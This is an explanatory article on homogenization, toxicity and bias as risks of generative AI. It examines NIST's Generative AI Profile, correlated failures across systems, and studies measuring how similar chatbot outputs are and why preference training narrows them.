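# Homogenization and toxicity as risks of generative AI

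## Harm in one output and harm in a pattern of outputs

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video resembling the material it learned from. A user enters a request, called a prompt, and the model returns an output. Language models, which produce text, assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, pick one at random according to those probabilities, and repeat until the text is complete, so the same prompt can produce a different output each time. A model can therefore produce many outputs, some likely and some rare, and any one user sees only a few of them.

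Few products are built on a model of their own. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. A chatbot, a search engine and a programming assistant may all use the same one. Sharing a model saves a great deal of work, and improving it improves every product built on it. But Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted product also inherits the model's defects, and observed that nearly all leading language systems of the time were already adapted from a few such models.

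Toxicity is rude, hateful or degrading content, such as an insult from a shop's chatbot in reply to a complaint about a late parcel. Harmful bias is the systematic stereotyping of a group, or worse treatment or performance for that group. For example, a chatbot that makes more mistakes in Hindi than in English on the same questions performs worse for Hindi speakers. Homogenization means that outputs or decisions become more alike than some stated comparison, such as human answers or independent models. For example, a chatbot might give the same joke to thirty people who ask for a wedding toast, where thirty human writers would have found different ones.

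Anyone who reads the insult can tell that it is harmful, but each toast may be fine on its own. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "instance harm", which one output causes by itself, from "distributional harm", which appears only when one looks at many outputs together. Its example of distributional harm uses the phrase "he was a doctor", which is unobjectionable on its own. But if a model makes its doctors male more often than any other gender when the prompt leaves gender open, the outputs may be harmful together even though none is harmful alone. Recognizing instance harm can still take some context. "They should all be killed" looks like a threat until one reads the sentence before it, which is about experiments with a bug in them.

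Toxicity is almost always a harm in a single output, while homogenization is by definition a pattern across outputs. Harmful bias can take either form, which causes much confusion. A chatbot may say that women make poor scientists, or it may never say this but rarely mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), on the chatbot Sparrow, uses these two cases to explain why rules about individual answers can prevent the insult without correcting the omission. It adds that measures against toxicity had sometimes made pattern harms worse in earlier work on other kinds of language model.

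Of the 17 tests of language-model harm that Rauh and colleagues classified, 13 looked for pattern harm, mostly in short texts. But in *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies of free writing mostly scored outputs one at a time, and so missed biases that emerge only across many outputs.

### A thousand stories about nurses

Suppose a model writes 1,000 inoffensive short stories set in hospitals, and the nurse in every one is a woman. Any single story is unremarkable, since most nurses are women; *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) uses a figure of about 13% for the share of men among US nurses. If an author picked each nurse's sex at random in that proportion, ten women in a row would come up about one time in four (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), so ten such stories would be weak evidence of narrowing. The chance drops below 5% at 22 in a row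 and below 1 in 10⁶⁰ at 1,000. If 1,000 people each receive one story, none of them can detect the narrowing from that story alone.

The calculation compares the stories with the American workforce, which is only one possible baseline. The stories would look even more skewed compared with an even split of men and women, but might not look skewed at all compared with the staff of a hospital in 1930. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US government's standards institute, acknowledges that any claim of harm presumes a baseline, and that people disagree about the right one when the harm is a disparity between groups.

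Real models come close to the invented case. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) had six image generators produce portraits of hospital staff, 100 images for each of five wordings, and sorted the results by eye. All 3,000 nurses were women. Five of the models drew surgeons overwhelmingly as men, while the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, drew women 77% of the time. Rios-Sialer collected about 200 very short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Three AI judges rated whether the nurse was a man on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.017.

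A safety filter, like the reader of one story, evaluates a single text at a time. It is typically a program that scores a text and then passes or blocks it, so it controls which texts can appear but not how often each one does. A model whose outputs all pass has a perfect record, whether it spreads them evenly over all the texts the filter allows, alternates between two, or produces the same one every time.

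A stricter filter would not help, because blocking every story about a female nurse would leave only stories about male ones. To arrive at 870 women and 130 men, the filter would have to block some acceptable stories at a particular rate. Someone would first have to work out that rate by comparing outputs in a large sample.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, put the point in terms of averages. Score each text 1 if it has a certain property and 0 if it does not. A rule that every text must be about sport requires an average of 1, and a checker can enforce it text by text, because a single 0 breaks it. A rule that half the texts must mention a female character requires an average of 0.5, and no text can score 0.5. Their remedy therefore works on the model and not on its outputs:

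1. Multiply the probability of each text by a weight that depends on its score.
2. Choose the weights so that the averages over a large sample come out as required.
3. Train the model towards the result, which is the set of probabilities that meets the requirement with the least departure from the original model.

If 20 of 1,000 stories had a male nurse and the target were 130, each of those 20 stories would have to become about 7.3 times as likely relative to the others. The invented set has no stories with a male nurse, so reweighting its stories can't produce any.

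### Repetition, similarity and reach

The complaint that AI makes everything the same conflates three situations. One model may give similar answers when asked the same thing many times (within-model repetition). Different models may give similar answers to the same request (cross-model similarity). And one model may have very many users.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They found both repetition within models and similarity between them, as most of the answers were versions of "time is a river". But either can occur without the other. If one model called every nurse Sarah and another called every nurse Maria, each would repeat itself, but their answers would not be similar. If two models each chose evenly among the same 500 names, a single answer from each would usually differ, but switching models would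 never produce a name outside those 500.

The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A user who is tired of one model's repetitions can switch to another model, but this won't help if the two give similar outputs. Jiang and colleagues doubt that combining several models adds much variety, for the same reason. The number of users is a separate issue, because having more users increases the harm from any fault, including faults unrelated to sameness. Bommasani and colleagues compare a foundation model to a part used in many makes of car or aircraft. A slur does more damage if it reaches a million people than if it reaches one, but either way a reader can identify it from a single output.

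### Ten systems that each fail one user in ten

Similarity between systems matters most when they make the same mistakes. Suppose ten symptom checkers each give a wrong answer to 10% of users, and every user consults all ten. The average user then gets 10 × 0.1 = 1 wrong answer. This holds whether or not the errors are linked, because the average depends only on each system's error rate.

The link changes who bears the failures. If they are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail the same user is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. Even if all of the roughly 8 billion people on Earth consulted the ten systems, the expected number in that position would be below one. If they coincide fully, the chance is 1 in 10. Even a weak link makes an enormous difference. Let all ten systems fail the same 1% of users, and let the remaining failures fall independently at whatever rate keeps each system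 at 10%:

| How the failures fall | Failures per average user | Users who meet no failure | Users whom all ten systems fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| On a shared 1% of users, otherwise independently | 1 | 38% | 1 in 100 |
| On exactly the same users | 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 |

A tester who examined one system at a time would measure a 10% failure rate in every row and could not tell the rows apart. Concentrating the failures on the same people has one advantage, which is that 90% of users never experience one. Whether it is worse to concentrate a fixed number of failures than to spread them depends on how much harm each failure does. It may hardly matter if the error is trivial, but if the error is a missed illness, a second or even a tenth opinion no longer protects the people in the last column.

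Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than independent failures would, and a person suffers systemic exclusion when every available system rejects or fails them. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this correlation by dividing the share of people whom all systems fail by the product of the systems' separate failure rates. Independent failures give a ratio of 1. In the bottom row of the table, the ratio for ten systems is a billion, but for two such systems it could not exceed 10, so ratios for different numbers of systems are not directly comparable. They worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built so similarly that they behave almost alike.

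The calculation treats the systems as independent, which is a convenient baseline but predicts poorly because some cases are hard for any system. Some excess over 1 in 10 billion would therefore occur without any monoculture, and choosing a fairer null model, meaning a statistical account of how often independent systems would agree, is itself a problem. The calculation also assumes that one person's success takes nothing from anyone else, which is true of symptom checkers but not of jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms that each hire one person. Ten candidates end up without work whether the firms share a ranking or each use their own, though a shared algorithm may change which ten.

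### When uniformity is wanted

Two chatbots should agree when someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight kinds according to what would count as a useful difference between two answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty. The number of divisors of 196 should always be given as nine, although a learner may benefit from seeing more than one way to work it out. For riddles or Mother's Day present ideas, variety is a large part of what makes answers useful. Jain and colleagues warn against pushing models towards variety in every task, because a model could then begin to misrepresent historical events just to give different answers.

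Good conduct should also be uniform. A chatbot should consistently refuse to abuse anyone. Rios-Sialer, who argues that homogenization should be a central concern of AI safety, grants that "not all homogenization is bad" and gives toxicity as the example, since developers want every output to have a toxicity score near zero.

An error that every chatbot makes is a mixed case. If they all give the same wrong dose, a pharmacist can find the mistake by checking one answer against a handbook, so the harm is in the single output. But the agreement makes the error more dangerous, because a patient who asks a second chatbot is reassured. Sameness becomes a harm that people can detect only by comparing outputs in two cases: when many different answers would have been acceptable, and when several systems fail the same people.

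People do not always agree on whether two outputs count as the same. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, annotators judged whether pairs of answers differed in a way that would matter to a user. Their judgements matched 99% of the time for questions with one right answer and 74% of the time for creative writing. NIST puts homogenization and harmful bias into a single risk category. It restricts the concern to "undesired homogeneity", so whoever applies its list of risks has to decide which homogeneity is undesired.

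## How a US risk list joined toxicity, bias and homogenization

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI in January 2023. Later that year President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion for generative AI. The Generative AI Profile came out as a draft in April 2024 and in final form that July. Both versions describe twelve risks, from help with chemical weapons to breaches of copyright, and suggest actions for organizations that build or use generative AI. In the final version, every action is labeled with the risks it addresses. An organization worried about homogenization would look up the actions with that label, so it matters which other problems the label covers.

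In April the label was "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", and in July it was "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". Several of the claims behind it changed too, as a comparison of NIST's draft with NIST's final text shows:

| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful speech | Same category as homogenization | Separate category |
| Examples of homogenization | Similar aesthetic styles, less varied content, promotion of select opinions or values | Repetitive aesthetic styles, less varied content |
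| Harm from homogenization | Outputs of lower quality | Errors, ill-founded decisions, stronger bias |
| Link with bias | Toxicity and bias can lead to homogenization | Bias and homogenization reinforce each other |
| What spreads from foundation models | Discrimination or exclusion | Overly uniform outputs and their effects |

NIST moved hateful speech to a category that had covered incitement and dangerous advice, and renamed that category "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". It also removed the word "toxicity" from the definitions and the actions. One of the tests NIST recommends for bias is called "Real Hateful or Harmful Prompts", which is apparently the well-known test RealToxicityPrompts with "Toxicity" replaced in the name.

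The final text gives no reason for the move, but the result roughly separates harm in a single output from harm in a pattern of outputs. Most of the harms that were not moved can be identified only by comparison, such as too few women among generated pictures of judges, worse answers in some languages, and outputs that are too uniform. The division is untidy because "stereotyping content" was moved with hate speech, and a thousand stories in which every nurse is a woman could come under either heading.

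NIST also dropped what was arguably the draft's most serious example of homogenization, the promotion of select opinions. If a chatbot gives millions of users the same view on a contested question, the uniformity matters even if the view is reasonable and inoffensive. The remaining examples, style and variety of content, make homogenization look more like a matter of taste.

### Whether bias and homogenization cause each other

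The draft gives no mechanism for its claim that toxicity can lead to homogenization, and it is hard to see how insults would make a model's other outputs more alike. Filtering out toxic text is a more plausible cause. If a filter removes harmless text about a minority along with the abuse, the remaining text is less varied.

In the final text, NIST calls bias and homogenization "mutually reinforcing," which implies that each increases the other. It describes overly uniform outputs amplifying harmful biases but does not explain how bias would increase uniformity.

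Stereotyping and homogenization are often the same fact described in two ways. Suppose a share *p* of the nurses in a set of stories are women and the rest are men. The chance that the nurses in two randomly chosen stories differ in sex is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when the sexes are equally common, about 23% when 87% of the nurses are women, and zero when all of them are. Going from 87% to 100% makes the stories both more stereotyped and more uniform, without either change causing the other.

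Reinforcement has to happen over time. For example, a developer might train a new model on the stories, and that model might exaggerate the skew. NIST describes such a loop for homogenization, through model collapse (the loss of rare content when models learn from generated data), but not for bias.

Bias and homogenization also don't always occur together. A chatbot that makes more mistakes in Hindi than in English is biased even if its mistakes vary widely. One that gives everybody the same wedding toast is repetitive without disadvantaging any group. Correcting a bias can also leave outputs just as uniform. If a developer responds to complaints that an image generator makes every surgeon a man by making every surgeon a woman, the stereotype is gone but the pictures are as alike as before.

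### Foundation models as bottlenecks

The word "homogenization" entered this discussion with a different meaning. In their 2021 report on foundation models, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues used it to describe the growing similarity in how developers build AI. Developers in many fields had first adopted the same learning algorithms, then the same network designs, and finally the same trained models. Similar outputs are one possible consequence of this trend.

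NIST uses "homogenization" to describe outputs, but it keeps the older idea that foundation models can act as "bottlenecks", or single points of failure, whose defects spread to the products built on them. The draft said that "discrimination or exclusion" could spread this way. The final text drops that phrase from its account of bottlenecks and refers instead to overly uniform outputs and the errors and biases that come with them.

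*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), by Shomik Jain and colleagues, is one of the works NIST cites, and NIST thanks Jain as a contributor in both versions of the profile. The paper uses "bottleneck" in yet another sense, taken from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, for whom it means a narrow place that people must pass through to reach an opportunity, such as an entrance exam. A foundation model behind a hundred wedding-toast apps is a bottleneck in NIST's sense, since one fault in it can affect them all, but not in Fishkin's, because nobody needs those apps to reach an opportunity. A model that screens applicants for most of the jobs in a city could be a bottleneck in both senses.

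The cited works support some of NIST's claims better than others:

- **Less varied content.** Padmakumar and He tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). Essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used an earlier model without that training.
- **Repetitive styles.** NIST cites *Art and the Science of Generative AI* (2023) by Epstein and colleagues, which is an overview and not an experiment.
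- **Bottlenecks.** *Algorithmic Pluralism* is a philosophical argument. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, did run tests, and its results were consistent for shared training data but mixed for shared foundation models.

The evidence is enough to support NIST's statement that these problems "can" result from foundation models, but not to establish that they usually do. None of these four works tests the draft's claim that toxicity leads to homogenization.

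### Risks that no single organization can see

In the draft, NIST distinguished system-level risks from ecosystem-level risks, which lie outside any one system or organization. Its examples of ecosystem-level risks included algorithmic monoculture and effects on labor markets. NIST advised documenting and measuring such risks by continuing to review the relevant literature.

The final text keeps the distinction and adds a level for particular applications. A footnote links monoculture to correlated failure in areas such as employment and lending. But another footnote sorts the twelve risks into broad groups and lists "Harmful Bias, and Homogenization" among technical faults of models. Its ecosystem group contains privacy, environmental impact and intellectual property. NIST offers this only as one possible scheme and notes that some risks fall into more than one group.

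The placement matters in practice because a developer can test its own model for faults but, as with the ten symptom checkers, can't detect a monoculture that way. NIST acknowledges part of this difficulty in an appendix, writing that current measurement gaps make ecosystem-level risks hard to estimate precisely.

### What the suggested actions measure

The final profile contains a little over 200 suggested actions, 57 of which are labeled "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". NIST sorts its actions by four functions. Of the 57, 12 concern governance, 9 mapping risks in context, 24 measurement, and 12 managing risks already identified.

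Only one of the 57 clearly measures homogeneity. It involves assessing the proportion of synthetic material in an organization's training data and verifying that the data is not "overly homogenous or GAI-produced" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). Two others could arguably count. One involves checking that duplicates have been removed from training data, and the other includes the share of AI-generated data in a long list of possible sources of bias. All three examine what goes into a model, and none involves giving a model the same open-ended request many times and comparing the answers, as Jiang and colleagues did with metaphors about time.

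Many of the other actions deal with bias, and some of those do involve looking for patterns. For instance, NIST suggests comparing a system's performance across demographic groups and having people label a sample of real outputs to find out how often denigrating content occurs. An organization with such a sample could also check it for repetition with little extra effort, but the profile does not include this step.

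Some uses of the label are puzzling, such as on a policy against generating child sexual abuse material and on one about keeping redundant copies of data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The total of 57 therefore overstates how much attention the category receives, and it overstates the attention to homogenization even more.

Several of the labeled actions extend beyond an organization's own system, mostly to its suppliers. These include checking vendors against databases of past incidents, planning for failures in third-party AI, and testing the supply chain for hazards such as tampered data. Another is working with outside researchers to keep up with methods of measurement. The only action that mentions algorithmic monoculture is keeping an up-to-date ranking of the organization's risks, "potentially" with special levels for monoculture and model collapse. No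 action involves comparing outputs, decisions or failures across organizations.

NIST suggests that organizations keep an inventory of their AI systems and record which foundation model, and which version, each one uses. Of NIST's suggested actions, this would help most with detecting a monoculture, but NIST links it to privacy, intellectual property and supply chains, among other risks, and not to homogenization. NIST also observes that developers reuse a limited number of foundation models because new ones are so difficult to train, but it puts this under "Value Chain and Component Integration" rather than homogenization.

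The profile's origins explain some of these gaps. NIST drew on a public working group that concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those topics, and a group focused on cultural variety or shared failure would presumably have produced different ones.

### Other official classifications

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many published lists and sorts them into domains and subdomains. PromptRiskDB's *Harmful Bias or Homogenization*, an online entry that appears to use the repository's headings, puts NIST's whole category under "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", within the domain "Discrimination & Toxicity". This groups toxicity with bias again, as in NIST's draft, though only at the domain level, and neither heading mentions homogenization. The repository does mention the homogenization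 of cultural experience, but in a separate subdomain on the devaluation of human work, so someone who searched only for discrimination would miss it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" without a list of subjects. Such a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products built on it.

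That last condition closely resembles NIST's bottleneck. The Act's introductory recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination as possible systemic risks, but not homogenization. A defect that one powerful model passed on to thousands of products could still qualify as a systemic risk, but a monoculture of weaker systems would not. For example, if ten employers used ten modest models that all rejected the same applicants, the cause might be shared training data rather than any model's capabilities. The Act has separate rules for hiring software, but they apply to one system at a time.

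### The profile since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The profile was already published and had always been voluntary, so it did not lapse. In July 2025 the White House released an AI Action Plan. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A revised version is in progress, according to the notice.

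The instruction names the general framework, not the Generative AI Profile. In June 2026, NIST's web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 profile and no replacement. The newest addition was an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A revised profile may well have a different name and number. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine learning in a new numbered series, "Super Intelligence (SI)", although an earlier guide with the same title was in its AI series.

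Homogenization is not among the subjects the White House wants removed. But if NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, some of the 57 actions would be obvious candidates for deletion. One recommends that the teams who measure risk include a range of demographic groups, and another calls for training materials on "diverse and inclusive content generation". The profile uses the word "diversity" for both a personnel policy and a statistical property of outputs, so an editor would have to distinguish the two.

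### One category or two

There is a good argument for keeping bias and homogenization together. Both can be invisible in a single output, and the same sample of outputs can reveal both. A team that looks only for bias might replace one uniform picture with another, while a team that looks only for variety might accept stories with different plots in which every nurse is a woman. A joint category makes one team responsible for both problems.

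In practice, though, bias has received most of the attention. An organization could carry out nearly all of the 57 actions and report that it had dealt with "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" without checking whether its outputs were repetitive. A separate heading for homogenization would have made this gap visible, because only one action, on training data, would have appeared under it. The heading would not by itself have supplied the missing tests, and NIST might have had little to add in 2024, when it limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence.

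The stronger reason to separate monoculture from stereotypes and repetition is that different parties can act on them. A developer can measure both stereotypes and repetition in its own model, so those two belong together. Detecting a monoculture takes someone who can see across organizations, such as a regulator or an industry body, so it fits better in NIST's category for supply chains. The inventories that NIST already recommends would be a start. If employers reported which foundation model their hiring software used, a regulator could count how many depended on the same one. The regulator would also need the employers' decisions on individual applicants to find out whether they were rejecting the same people.

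## Similar answers from different chatbots

The metaphors about time were one small part of *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues concluded that models from different companies converge on the same ideas. Models do repeat themselves, and in a later comparison they resembled one another more than people did, but the resemblance is weaker than the original figures suggest.

### A hundred open-ended requests

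Jiang and colleagues took real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They kept 37,426 short, harmless requests in English that users had sent to GPT-4. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each request had one valid answer or many. The result was Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests. About 58% call for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. GPT-4o also assigned these categories, and human annotators agreed with it about 75% of the time.

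For the main test, the team chose 100 requests that people had confirmed were open-ended. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, or 125,000 in total. A common setting excluded the least likely continuations.

### Turning similarity into a number

Nobody could compare so many answers by eye, so Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors can therefore serve as a similarity score, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For *n* answers with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is:

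mean similarity = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

The product zᵢ · zⱼ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of the vector zᵢ. Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs. With fifty answers from each of two models, pairing every answer from the first with every answer from the second makes 2,500 pairs.

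Very different sets of answers can have the same average similarity. Suppose two answers score 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. A large set of answers would then average 0.8 if it were split evenly between two ideas, or if 71% of the answers shared one idea and each of the rest had its own.

### What the 25 models produced

Within-model repetition was high. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

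Similarity between different models was a little lower, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some of their answers shared wording. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, although this is less surprising in models from one family.

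Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and selected the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Choosing a baseline for these numbers is harder. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection, mostly to unrelated requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues caution that this is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". Two people's descriptions of a line of iPhone cases would also score far above 0.2, because both would be about phones and cases.

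### Rivers, weavers and thieves

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison, using answers from 43 models supplied by Jiang's team. It looked at pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when they were identified by grouping the vectors and 0.70 when they were identified by having a language model label the ideas. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

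Some convergence remains under this test. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The share was two to three times as high, at 61%, among all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. Fifty answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight is well short of complete mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 truly different writers.

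The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, metaphors about time, also needs correcting. The answers had one dominant image, a river, and many rare ones. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the metaphors in two dimensions and seen two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from the 43 models, 90% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. In a new sample from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river.

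This correction makes the concentration look worse, but it also offers some hope of a remedy, because a prompt can bring out images that a model already produces occasionally. However, the variety is less than it seems, because many of the rare images came from answers that offered several metaphors, mostly from five of the 15 models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so models are generally less repetitive than this example suggests.

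People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might just be reproducing a human habit. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues started collecting human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### A comparison with human answers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 requests in 13 languages, most with about three human answers each. They then collected 50 answers to every request from each of 23 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The similarity of two answers to the same request depended on where they came from:

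| Source of the two answers | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between different models and different people, which gives a gap of 0.093. The larger gap, 0.200, comes from comparing repeated answers from one model with answers from several people, because the researchers could not ask the volunteers the same thing 50 times. Davey and colleagues defend the second comparison by arguing that people hear from many other people but may all consult the same chatbot. Based on the table, a user also seems to get more variety from switching models than from asking one model again, but less than from asking another person.

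The human figure is lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured for model answers with different ideas. The comparison is only weak evidence because the requests were different, but a common chatbot style may make answers score as similar even when their ideas differ.

Basque was the only language in which different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. A single model's answers in Basque were still more alike than people's, but the gap was 0.076, the smallest of the 13 languages, compared with 0.270 in Russian.

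Basque is also among the languages that these models handle worst. The two smallest versions of Google's Gemma 3 sometimes produced incoherent strings of characters in Basque and Japanese. Such strings have little in common, so they score low on similarity and are counted as varied answers. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less alike than people, and each included either the smallest Gemma or the smallest Qwen. More generally, the better a model translated into a language, the more its answers in that language resembled one another compared with human answers. This is a correlation, and Davey and colleagues do not claim that better command of a language reduces variety.

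Embedding models learn from text that may be mostly English, which could distort scores in other languages. Davey and colleagues therefore repeated the single-model comparison with two other embedding models and found gaps of 0.143 and 0.200. They also measured similarity without embeddings, by dividing the number of four-character sequences that two answers share by the number that occur in either. Answers from the same model scored 0.275 on average, and answers from different people scored 0.133. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the result.

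These checks make within-model repetition a solid finding. Davey and colleagues did not repeat them when comparing different models, so the evidence for cross-model similarity is weaker. It comes from one embedding model and about three human answers per request, with no adjustment for length. It also covers only what models write, not the mistakes they make, so two chatbots that use the same metaphor could still get different facts wrong.

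### Three possible causes

Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model mostly gives a few typical answers, even though many others would be valid. They have proposed several causes, which can operate together.

One reason different chatbots give similar answers is that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, mostly from the web. If rivers are the most common image for time in that text, each model can independently learn to favor that image.

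Another possible cause is that developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model then reproduces the older model's patterns. If two companies use answers from the same model, their own models may come to resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues mention both shared data and synthetic text as possible explanations, but could not test them because companies keep their training details secret.

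The third is preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters favor answers a model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference for familiar text is known as typicality bias. A simple model of preference training shows how it narrows the output:

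1. Let *p* be the original probability of an answer. Training multiplies *p* by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly the model stays close to its original behavior.
2. Suppose all the answers are equally good, but raters' taste for the familiar adds α log *p* to the reward. The multiplier then becomes *p* raised to the power α/β, apart from a constant.
3. The new probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 + α/β. Since this power is greater than 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

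For example, a model might compare time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 10%. If α equals β, training squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the ratings themselves are biased.

Developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set and compared their ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model can therefore push a chatbot towards one of several good answers even when raters consider the others about as good.

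### Experiments on the causes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. All of them start from the same base model, which has only learned to predict text. Two of them, Think and Instruct, then go through three stages: training on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. RL-Zero skips the first two. The researchers measured variety as the average distance between answers' vectors across 15 tasks, and expressed each change as a share of the base model's variety:

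| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think's example answers came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The table therefore fits the view that imitating a few other models makes a model's output less varied, and in Think this had happened before preference training began. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the example answers also differed in content, and Instruct started from the version of Think that had lost 62% of its variety. Instruct then recovered some of that variety.

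Losing variety was not always bad. Some of the lost answers to mathematical and programming tasks were wrong. On a set of story prompts, Think and Instruct lost more than 60% of their variety, but a judge model picked their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, and the judge picked its stories only about half the time. Think's stories also used more varied wording than the base model's, which could hide how much more alike their content had become.

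Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked whether training on example answers creates a model's preferred ideas or only reveals them. They trained a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. Its metaphors still clustered around particular images for four of the five topics. They then added one deliberately odd metaphor for each topic, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The trained model did not reproduce the sandwich image, and 48% of its metaphors about time used a river. When the added example instead used the image already most common for its topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers.

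Fortier and colleagues conclude that example answers can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because their own odd metaphor for time did start appearing in answers after five to seven repetitions. Real training sets could easily contain a phrase that many times.

The researchers also got base models to give similar answers without further training. Llama's metaphors for time varied when it was given a plain sentence to complete, but 87% used a river when they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front. With the same opening, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly used a thief. For doubt, all three models most often used a shadow. Some of the similarity between chatbots may therefore come from text they share, though the three models did not all prefer the same image for time.

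*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the similarity more to preference training than to training on example answers. It compares one model at three stages by sorting ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups of similar answers. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 in the base model to 8.6 after training on example answers and 8.0 after preference training, so the two kinds of training contributed about equally by this measure. The evidence against preference training is the share of questions where all ten answers fell into one group. That share rose from 1.5% to 4.0% after preference training, a difference of only five questions.

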